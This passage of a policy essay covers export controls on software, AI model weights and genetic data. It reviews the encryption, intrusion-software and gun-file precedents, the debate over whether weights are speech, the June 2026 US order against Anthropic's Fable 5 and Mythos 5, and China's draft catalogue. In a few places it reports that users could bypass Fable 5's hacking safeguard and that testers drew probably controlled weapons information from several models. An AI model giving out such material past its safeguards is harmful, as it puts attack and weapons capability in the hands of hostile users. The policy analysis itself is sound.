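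The authorities first have to know which companies to visit. Bromley and Brockmann found that many spyware suppliers seem to avoid export-control conferences and other events where officials might notice them. One government identified likely exporters with the help of its cybersecurity agency. Another consulted the agencies that bought surveillance tools for its military and police.

Other cases can start when an employee reports the company or the company reports itself. A company has a reason to report its own breach if it expects the authorities to find out anyway or to treat it more leniently for reporting it. Investigators with a warrant can then search emails and computers for transfers that never appeared in the official records.

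Outsiders can also find evidence, as when Amnesty International reported in 2024 that the Serbian authorities were using spyware and phone-extraction tools against journalists and activists. An expert can examine a spyware victim's phone, but when a laboratory abroad runs a copied model or analyses a copied genome, there may be no victim who notices.

American officials can also make checks abroad after a shipment, as far as the host country's laws allow. They can see whether a machine is where the buyer promised to keep it, but they can learn much less about a file from a visit.

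Penalty figures would not show how well the system works because, like the record of stolen model weights, they include only the cases that were discovered.

### Whom the controls reach

Export controls on intangible transfers are easiest to enforce against a large domestic company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The department did not have to detect any transfers, because it knew which company to contact and the company had a great deal to lose by refusing. But Americans also lost access, although the order covered only foreign nationals, and within two weeks a lawsuit was challenging the order's legal basis.

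Smaller exporters are harder to reach, even when they intend to comply. Brockmann warns that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters, or that control lists cover the models and data they work with. Governments can raise awareness through guidance and visits, though Bromley and Maletta describe licensing and enforcement authorities as already stretched.

Anonymous recipients are a more basic problem. For some encryption software, US rules let a company offer downloads abroad if its website checks that the visitor's internet address does not belong to a foreign government and the visitor confirms that the software is not for government use. These checks would stop an honest official, but a spy could pass them by using a private connection and giving a false confirmation.

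Resellers and brokers can divert controlled items even when the exporter is careful. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that such intermediaries reportedly helped the spyware trade expand despite regional export controls and trade bans. Files are easier to divert than machines because a reseller can send a copy to a prohibited customer and keep the original to show an inspector.

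Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why American agencies have imposed so few. That judgement is most convincing for published models and for foreign developers outside American jurisdiction. It is weaker for the unpublished weights of a large American company, which can restrict access, keep logs and hire lawyers to interpret the rules. Controls on genetic data would likewise be more effective for a national biobank than for a small clinic.

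## What did earlier controls on software achieve?

The United States has tried to restrict exports of software, most notably encryption, tools for breaking into computers and design files for 3D-printed guns. In each case anyone could copy the files, and officials ended up with a narrower rule than they started with. The rules had quite different effects on large companies, independent researchers and people determined to get the files.

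### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s the US State Department classed most encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed the same kind of licence as for a weapon. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quotes a senior official's reasons. American intelligence relied on reading foreign communications, and the official feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to prevent this.

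Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then PGP's source code was also on sale as a book. The rules exempted printed source code but not the same code on a floppy disk, so anyone abroad could buy the book and scan or retype its pages.

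The controls had more effect on commercial software. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave most foreign customers one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. Bernstein had noticed that they covered encryption but not hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file. Bernstein's program, Snuffle, showed how to turn almost any hash function into an encryption system. Its source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything alone. The State Department nevertheless told Bernstein that publishing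 the code, a set of English instructions or even the academic paper about it would require a licence. It withdrew the claim about the paper after Bernstein sued.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They concluded that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and these rules had few. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court.

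The government answered that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The judges replied that speech keeps its protection even when it also has a practical function.

The ruling that code is speech did not last, though people often cite the case as having settled the question. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict but lost in 2003 for lack of standing, meaning the court did not find that they affected him in a way that allowed him to sue.

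The government loosened its controls in stages. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In 2000 the Commerce Department let programmers publish encryption source code without a licence if they told officials where to find it. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review.

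The US government once controlled encryption as a munition, and some duties remain. Until 2021, anyone who published encryption source code had to email its internet address to the government. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Commerce Department dropped this duty for most published code that year. The duty still applies to "non-standard" cryptography, which generally means proprietary or unpublished methods.

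The weak export versions caused security problems for much longer. Many web servers kept accepting the old short keys to work with old browsers. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers and servers use these keys, so a measure intended for foreigners also put Americans at risk.

### Did the encryption controls fail?

The usual view is that US export controls on encryption software failed. An essay on AI export controls from CEPA, a Washington think tank, repeats this view, saying that the earlier controls left innocent internet users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they achieved their purpose. The availability of PGP, a free encryption program, supports this view. A terrorist group or foreign army that wanted strong encryption in 1995 could have had it for free, and the people American intelligence most wanted to monitor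 had the strongest reason to get it.

On another reading, the controls succeeded in delaying mass use of strong encryption. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their computer or browser and never install a separate program. Intelligence agencies could therefore keep reading most foreign traffic as long as the standard products had weak encryption or none, even if a few experts used PGP. The dates fit this account fairly well, since foreign buyers had to wait until about 2000 for mass-market products as strong as the PGP program Zimmermann gave away in 1991.

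But export controls can explain only part of the delay. Encryption also slowed down the computers of the time, and websites had to pay for the certificates it required. Most American websites didn't encrypt ordinary pages, even though Americans could use strong encryption throughout. Most web traffic was still unencrypted more than a decade after the government relaxed the rules.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in commercial products by several years but did little to stop determined users. Whether that counts as success depends on whom a government is worried about. A similar delay for AI models might preserve a commercial lead or reduce casual misuse. It would do much less against a foreign intelligence service, which would be willing to go to far more trouble than a PGP user did.

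### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their control list. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The entry defined intrusion software as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract data or change how programs run. It controlled the systems used to create, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

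Attack methods were already circulating among researchers and criminals in many countries. Finished spyware was less widely available because its makers sold it privately and had to keep updating it as Apple, Google and others fixed the flaws it relied on.

When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, security researchers objected that defenders use much the same tools and knowledge as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it by sending the program's maker a short piece of code that exploits it. If the maker was abroad, the researcher could have needed a licence, and the flaw would have gone unfixed while officials considered the application. A company might also have needed a licence before its American staff could discuss a new attack with a foreign colleague in the same office. The department planned to refuse most applications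 involving previously unknown flaws, which defenders most urgently need to hear about.

The department received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and shelved the proposal. American diplomats then asked Wassenaar's other members to rewrite the entry. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to cyber attacks.

The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) paired the new controls with a licence exception called ACE ("authorized cybersecurity exports"). The exception lets companies send the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence, but restricts sales to certain governments and to countries of concern.

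Such a control can still affect a known company. In 2016 the Italian government withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, which then had to seek permission for individual sales outside the EU. Other suppliers and intermediaries continued to sell spyware, and the Serbian authorities were using it against journalists years later. The rewritten entry did much less harm to defenders than the 2015 proposal would have, but there is little sign that either version made spyware hard to buy.

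### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that campaigns against gun control, posted the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make nearly all its parts. Forbes reported more than 100,000 downloads in two days.

The State Department then told Defense Distributed to take the files down while officials decided whether they needed an export licence, on the grounds that posting them online made them available to foreigners. The group complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites, and the department could not remove them.

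The group sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. A federal appeals court in New Orleans declined in 2016 to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that publication could permanently harm national security, whereas the group's loss would be temporary if it later won. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let the group publish, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release hours before it was due.

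The government later moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's, and in 2021, after more litigation, it moved the gun files too. The present rule requires a licence to post a file on the internet if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it directly to make a gun or its frame. The rule does not cover drawings in a printed book or general discussion of gun design.

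Prosecutors can use the rule to bring a case against an American who posts such files openly, and it may discourage some people from doing so. But it has not made the designs scarce. People still share the Liberator's files, and designers in other countries have produced better guns. A designer in Germany created one of the best known, the FGC-9.

### What decided the outcome

Five conditions seem to have mattered most.

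| Condition | Encryption | Intrusion software | Gun files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Any skilled programmer | Many researchers, fewer spyware makers | Hobbyists with design software |
| Foreign availability | Wide | Wide | Wide soon after the first release |
| Already public | Methods and some programs | Many methods, but not the best spyware | Yes, within two days |
| Breadth of the definition | Broad, including academic code | Broad enough to cover defenders' tools | Narrow since 2021: files ready for a machine |
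| Cost to defenders and researchers | High | High | Low |

Public availability best explains why the controls did not keep these files from spreading. Officials acted against PGP and the Liberator only after the files were published, when an order to the original publisher could no longer stop other people from sharing copies. The spyware makers were somewhat easier to control because they kept their products private.

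The burden on legitimate users better explains which controls lasted. Software companies, banks and researchers all wanted the encryption rules relaxed, and the people who defend computer networks opposed the 2015 proposal. The gun-file rule had opponents too, but hardly anyone needed the files for legitimate work. Its survival is little evidence of how well it works, because a rule that seriously burdens few people can stay in force long after the files have spread.

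A narrow definition reduced the damage but made a rule easier to avoid. Bernstein showed this with Snuffle, which turned an uncontrolled hash function into a controlled encryption program. A definition broad enough to cover the hash function would also have covered software for checking files for errors.

### Are model weights speech?

A licensing scheme for publishing model weights would probably face the same free-speech challenge as the encryption rules did. The First Amendment restrains only governments in the United States, but many leading developers are there. EFF, a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, responded to the June 2026 order against Anthropic by arguing that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. It considers export controls especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards.

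Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that serve mainly as instructions to a machine, and even an expert cannot understand them without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein accepts some exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights to protest against AI regulation, or when restricting the weights would stop people from using models at all. But most people use models through a hosted service and do not need the weights.

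Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model, but not the weights. They compare weights to object code and read the Bernstein ruling as denying object code protection. But the Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code in that ruling, because Snuffle did not involve any.

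The opposing case, made in an essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, is that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn. Another Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a model's answers are not well understood as communication between humans, since the user and the developer may both reject them. It still allows that model weights may have some constitutional protection.

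Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about what weights are mostly for. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a court could give that use more importance than Rozenshtein does. The dispute may also matter less than either side suggests, because the government can still regulate protected code. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment covered the source code of a program for unlocking DVDs, then upheld an order against distributing it. The judges found that the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

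Because it is uncertain whether model weights are speech, Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any scheme that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Bernstein ruling suggests what these might be. Under the Supreme Court precedent it applied, a licensing authority must decide within a short, fixed time, and a rejected applicant must get a prompt court hearing. The precedent also requires the authority to go to court and prove its case if it wants to suppress something, though judges disagree about whether this applies to every licensing scheme.

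The authority would also need definite criteria, because developers and judges would struggle to apply a standard as vague as the national interest. A law might, for example, let the government refuse permission to publish a model that passes a stated test of its ability to break into computer networks. A developer could run the test before applying, and a judge could check the result.

Mark and Scher think a scheme with proper procedures would probably survive a legal challenge even if weights counted as speech. They see more risk in classifying AI research as secret, because the government would then have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They also expect that Congress would have to pass a new law, and that agencies may struggle to keep up with AI development. Short deadlines would make this harder, since an authority might have only weeks to test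 a model whose abilities even its developer did not yet fully understand.

Even a well-designed law could face legal obstacles. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

Controls on publishing genetic data could also raise a free-speech objection. Rozenshtein considers the argument that weights deserve protection as scientific data, like the raw output of a DNA sequencer, and answers that people mainly use weights to operate a machine. That answer would apply less well to a virologist who publishes a viral sequence as a research finding. But a hospital that sells its patients' genomes to a foreign company contributes little to scientific debate, and the patients have a strong interest in privacy.

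### How AI models and genetic data differ

A student could write Snuffle in a few pages, and one programmer started PGP, but no individual could train a leading AI model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and most of the necessary computing power is in the United States and China. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, that different parties control. A government that cannot stop people copying a finished model may therefore still be able to control some of what goes into making one.

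Foreign availability is also more limited than it was for encryption, at least for now. When British and American testers gave Kimi K3 41 recent flaws in web-browser software, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The free encryption program, by contrast, was as strong as anything the controls kept out of foreign shops. A control on closed AI models would therefore have an advantage to protect, though Woodward and Rogoyski consider that the gap is narrowing.

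Delaying the spread of AI models may be more useful than delaying the spread of encryption was. PGP's methods remained useful for decades, while an AI model can fall behind the best within months. A government that kept a new model's weights from a rival for a year would preserve much of its own commercial and military advantage, and defenders could use the time to fix the software flaws the model had found. After the delay, the model could still attack any system whose owner had not installed the fixes.

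The cost of training hardware does not restrict access to a model after its weights are published, because anyone can download them without paying for training. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For closed models, the obvious chokepoint is the developer, so in this respect they resemble commercial spyware more than PGP.

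Controls on AI models could also repeat the mistake of the 2015 proposal. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts and executives complained that the June 2026 order kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. An exception like ACE might help, but officials would have to distinguish defenders looking for flaws from attackers doing the same.

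Human genomic data has many sources but is harder to replace than encryption software or AI models. A foreign programmer can write a new encryption program, and a foreign laboratory with enough money can train a comparable model, but nobody can work out the genomes of half a million Britons without data from those people or their relatives. Controls on an unpublished national dataset could therefore protect something that rivals cannot make themselves. Pathogen data is more like encryption software, because any laboratory with a sample of the pathogen and a sequencing machine can reproduce the sequence.

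## How have the United States and China tried to control exports of AI models?

The United States wrote its first export control on model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Trump administration never enforced it, but in June 2026 it ordered one company, Anthropic, to deny all foreigners access to two models. China published draft controls in October 2026. They would restrict moving the most advanced closed models abroad but would not restrict hosted access, whereas the American order mainly affected people with hosted access.

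### The Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with AI chips. It also added an entry, 4E091, to the US control list for the weights of the largest closed models. The entry covered those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding's guide, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would take about four months.

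A developer can work out from its own records, usually before training ends, whether a model will cross such a threshold, but nobody can tell from the finished file because the weights do not show how much computation went into training them. The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, since developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less.

The control exempted published weights of any size, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. In January 2025 no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the second exemption made little difference at first. Later it would have loosened the control whenever open-weight models caught up with closed ones. If a Chinese company had published a strong model, for example, its American competitors would have been free to export weaker closed models.

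Exporters would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but companies based in 18 allied countries could have received them without one if they kept them in a facility that met American standards for computer security and staff vetting. Officials would normally have refused a licence for customers based in other countries. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, including fine-tuned and quantized versions. An Indian laboratory that trained a very large closed model on such chips might have needed American permission to send it to Brazil.

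The storage conditions went further than an ordinary export licence. Officials could not track unauthorised copies of the weights, so they tried to prevent copying by regulating the buildings where exported weights were stored.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about AI chips. The bureau confirmed there that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the rule was never tested in practice.

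### The order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme that let developers show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had held Mythos back from wide release because it was very good at breaking into computers. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

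On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials believed that users could bypass the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from looking for software flaws. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

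Anthropic had no list of its users' nationalities. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let in foreign nationals living in America, and it would have shut out Americans travelling abroad. Anthropic said it could not separate out foreign users at short notice and switched both models off for everyone, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

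Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific buyers in China, often before it issues a public rule. The department had never used one so broadly, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out.

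The letters can be issued quickly because few people have to approve them. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but they did not review this order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that no review was necessary.

The government's motives are still in dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, so some observers suspected that officials were singling it out. The administration said it acted because Amazon had warned about the flaw in the safeguards and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.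 Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked to see the technical evidence. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained on sale. If so, the order took little away from a foreign intelligence service. The tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest there was some advantage to protect, though they cannot show how much a user could get out of Fable 5 by evading its safeguards.

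Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let approved American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for these and future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

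The order also changed how other companies behaved, or at least made it harder for them to refuse government requests. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners whose names it had shared with the government, which had requested the limit without a public order. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

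### Does hosted access count as an export?

Lutnick's order treated the use of Fable 5 from abroad as an export of the model, even when the weights stayed in an American data centre. For example, a lawyer in Toronto asking the model to check a contract would count as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since, and the law firm Mayer Brown found that they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

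The deemed-export rule for foreigners inside the United States does not obviously help the government either. It requires a release of technology or source code, and someone who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or code.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without its weights, and Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this to its models. On this view, a foreign customer who can ask enough questions can obtain part of the technology.

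The Harvard Law Review essay on the order responds that access to a model should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled. It compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from it.

This comparison works well for a foreign student in Boston but less well for the lawyer in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For users abroad, Anthropic's defenders can argue more simply that nobody sent the model anywhere. Distilling a model takes a massive number of questions, so the government's distillation argument might justify limits on customers who send automated requests in bulk, but it hardly justifies cutting off someone who checks a few contracts a week.

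Even if access to a model can count as a release, the law has to control the model itself. Controlled technology has to be necessary for some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify one for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which does not obviously justify denying access to Canadians.

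Lutnick also cited the department's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This power does not depend on the customer's country, but according to an expert cited by Dawn, the department had never used it before. The four House members asked whether officials had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, which the members understood the act to require.

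The department could have sought a firmer legal basis. It could have put the models on its control list, but it had already announced the end of the list's only entry for model weights, which did not cover hosted access. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category called 0Y521, in which the bureau could publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. The Harvard Law Review essay also considers economic sanctions, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions law protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

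The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would settle part of the question by letting the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think the bureau lacks this power today. That is some evidence against the June order, though legislators also write bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

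Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The department lifted the order a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted and left the court with less reason to rule. The same dispute could easily arise again over another model.

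### Are a model's answers exports?

Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains the information someone needs to build a controlled item, such as a missile guidance system. This avoids the argument about whether a user receives the model, because the answer is plainly released to the user. The June order did not use this theory, since it named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

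Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American export rules should apply to information written by AI models as they do to information written by engineers, because the rules define controlled information by its content. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on military technology. The testers asked straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and other defence equipment. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category.

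The testers did not build anything from the answers, so the models may have produced text that looked like a controlled design but would not have worked. On the other hand, the testers did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, which a foreign weapons laboratory surely would.

Much of the information in a model comes from public websites, and export rules exempt published information. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that appear in none of its sources, and giving those instructions to one user in a private chat does not publish them.

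If such an answer is an export, the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards apply. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company could be fined even if a user tricked the model into giving the answer.

AI companies would find it very hard to comply with export controls on their models' answers. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the result depends on who receives it. It might be legal to give an answer to a Canadian in Canada but not to a Russian in Russia. A model has to reply in seconds to someone who can lie about their nationality and location. Refusing every question that touches on aerospace, advanced manufacturing or computing would avoid the risk of breaking the rules but make the model useless to many legitimate customers.

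Developers have an easier task with their own staff, who may be using stronger models with fewer safeguards. An employer knows its employees' nationalities and can log what they ask the models. Universities and defence companies already manage foreign staff this way under technology control plans.

Treating answers as exports has one clear advantage over the June order, because it targets dangerous information without restricting contract checking. But it would not affect a user abroad who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

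### China's draft catalogue

Since 2001 China has kept a public catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all, or may export only with a licence. Companies can export other technologies without a licence but have to register the contract, as China's Ministry of Commerce (2025) explained when it revised the catalogue in July 2025.

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) invited comments until 15 November.

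The prohibited AI entries include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and software that generates malicious code and keeps altering it. They also include high-performance agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, if they are used mainly in defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

Large general-purpose models fall into the restricted tier. Rong Zhihui sets out the thresholds in Rong (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

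- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, are restricted too, whatever their size.

The first figure is the same as in the Diffusion Rule, so American and Chinese officials share one definition of a very large model. The parameter count has the advantage that anyone with the model file can check it. But a developer could stay just below 2 trillion parameters, or prune a larger model until it fits. The ranking might cover such a model, but with some uncertainty, because a model's rank can change whenever a competitor releases a new one.

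Separate tests apply to agents. One covers planning software that can divide a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the division and 90 per cent success on the steps. Another covers systems that choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools. Rong expects these tests to affect agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu if the companies transfer it abroad or install it there. Another set of conditions, meant for military uses, includes beating 90 per cent of people at standard strategy games. Some Chinese engines that play computer games could meet this condition.

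Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft names no models. At least three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, according to Rong. The controls would matter most for ERNIE 5.0, because it is closed. The ministries exempt technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, which covers the published weights of the other three models.

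China's draft rules would treat ways of selling AI abroad differently depending on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to a ministry spokesperson whose answers are reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A company could offer foreigners hosted access to a restricted model through an app, website or API without a licence, but would need one to install the model on computers abroad. It could get that licence automatically if the computers belong to its own overseas cloud, where the risk is easier to control. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device would be exempt, although their weights do leave China.

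New open-source releases also qualify for automatic licences, which the spokesperson said companies would receive almost as soon as they applied. The burden is small, but a Chinese developer whose model is on the list would still have to notify the state before releasing it, whereas the American rule on published material lets developers put a model's weights online without telling anyone.

From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, the ministries require companies to register before they export any technology in the draft catalogue. This applies when companies sell the technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or come under foreign ownership or control, and it includes transfers already under way. On the form, companies must state who is sending and receiving the technology, along with its destination country, purpose and value. Companies judge for themselves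 whether their technology falls under the draft.

Two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered under the system and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The account has an interest in showing that the rules are easy to follow, but two quick registrations fit the spokesperson's description. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly wanted clearer practical instructions.

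The duty to register a change of ownership is probably in part a response to the attempted sale of Manus, an AI agent that became famous in early 2025. Its developers built it in China, moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and agreed in December to sell the company to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Rong sees the case as an important reason for the new controls, which would let officials learn of such a deal before it closes.

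The five biomedicine entries cover pathogens, cell and gene therapy, and drugs made from short strands of DNA or RNA. The draft would prohibit exports of the pathogen technology, which the spokesperson justified on grounds of public health and biosecurity. It would also prohibit exports of Chinese companies' own platforms for making cell and gene therapies, but the companies could still license these to foreign partners or use them for research and manufacturing for foreign clients. Exporting methods for finding new targets for such therapies would require an export licence, which would be automatic if the company licensed the method and kept ownership. Restricted technologies also qualify for automatic export licences for public health emergencies, humanitarian relief and joint research abroad.

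The ministry describes these as controls on laboratory methods and know-how. The state could not use them to find out where a Chinese patient's genome or a virus sequence had gone.

### What each government could see and stop

| | Diffusion Rule | June 2026 order | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models above any of three thresholds, or trained on sensitive data |
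| Hosted access | Free | Licence needed for any foreign person | Free |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not relevant, as both models were closed | Exempt once public; automatic licence for new releases |
| What officials learn | Who applies for a licence | Who is on the approved list, and later what misuse Anthropic reports | Recipient, country, purpose and value of each registered export |
| What they can stop | Lawful transfers of weights | Use of the models, within hours | Lawful transfers of closed models, and sales of companies |

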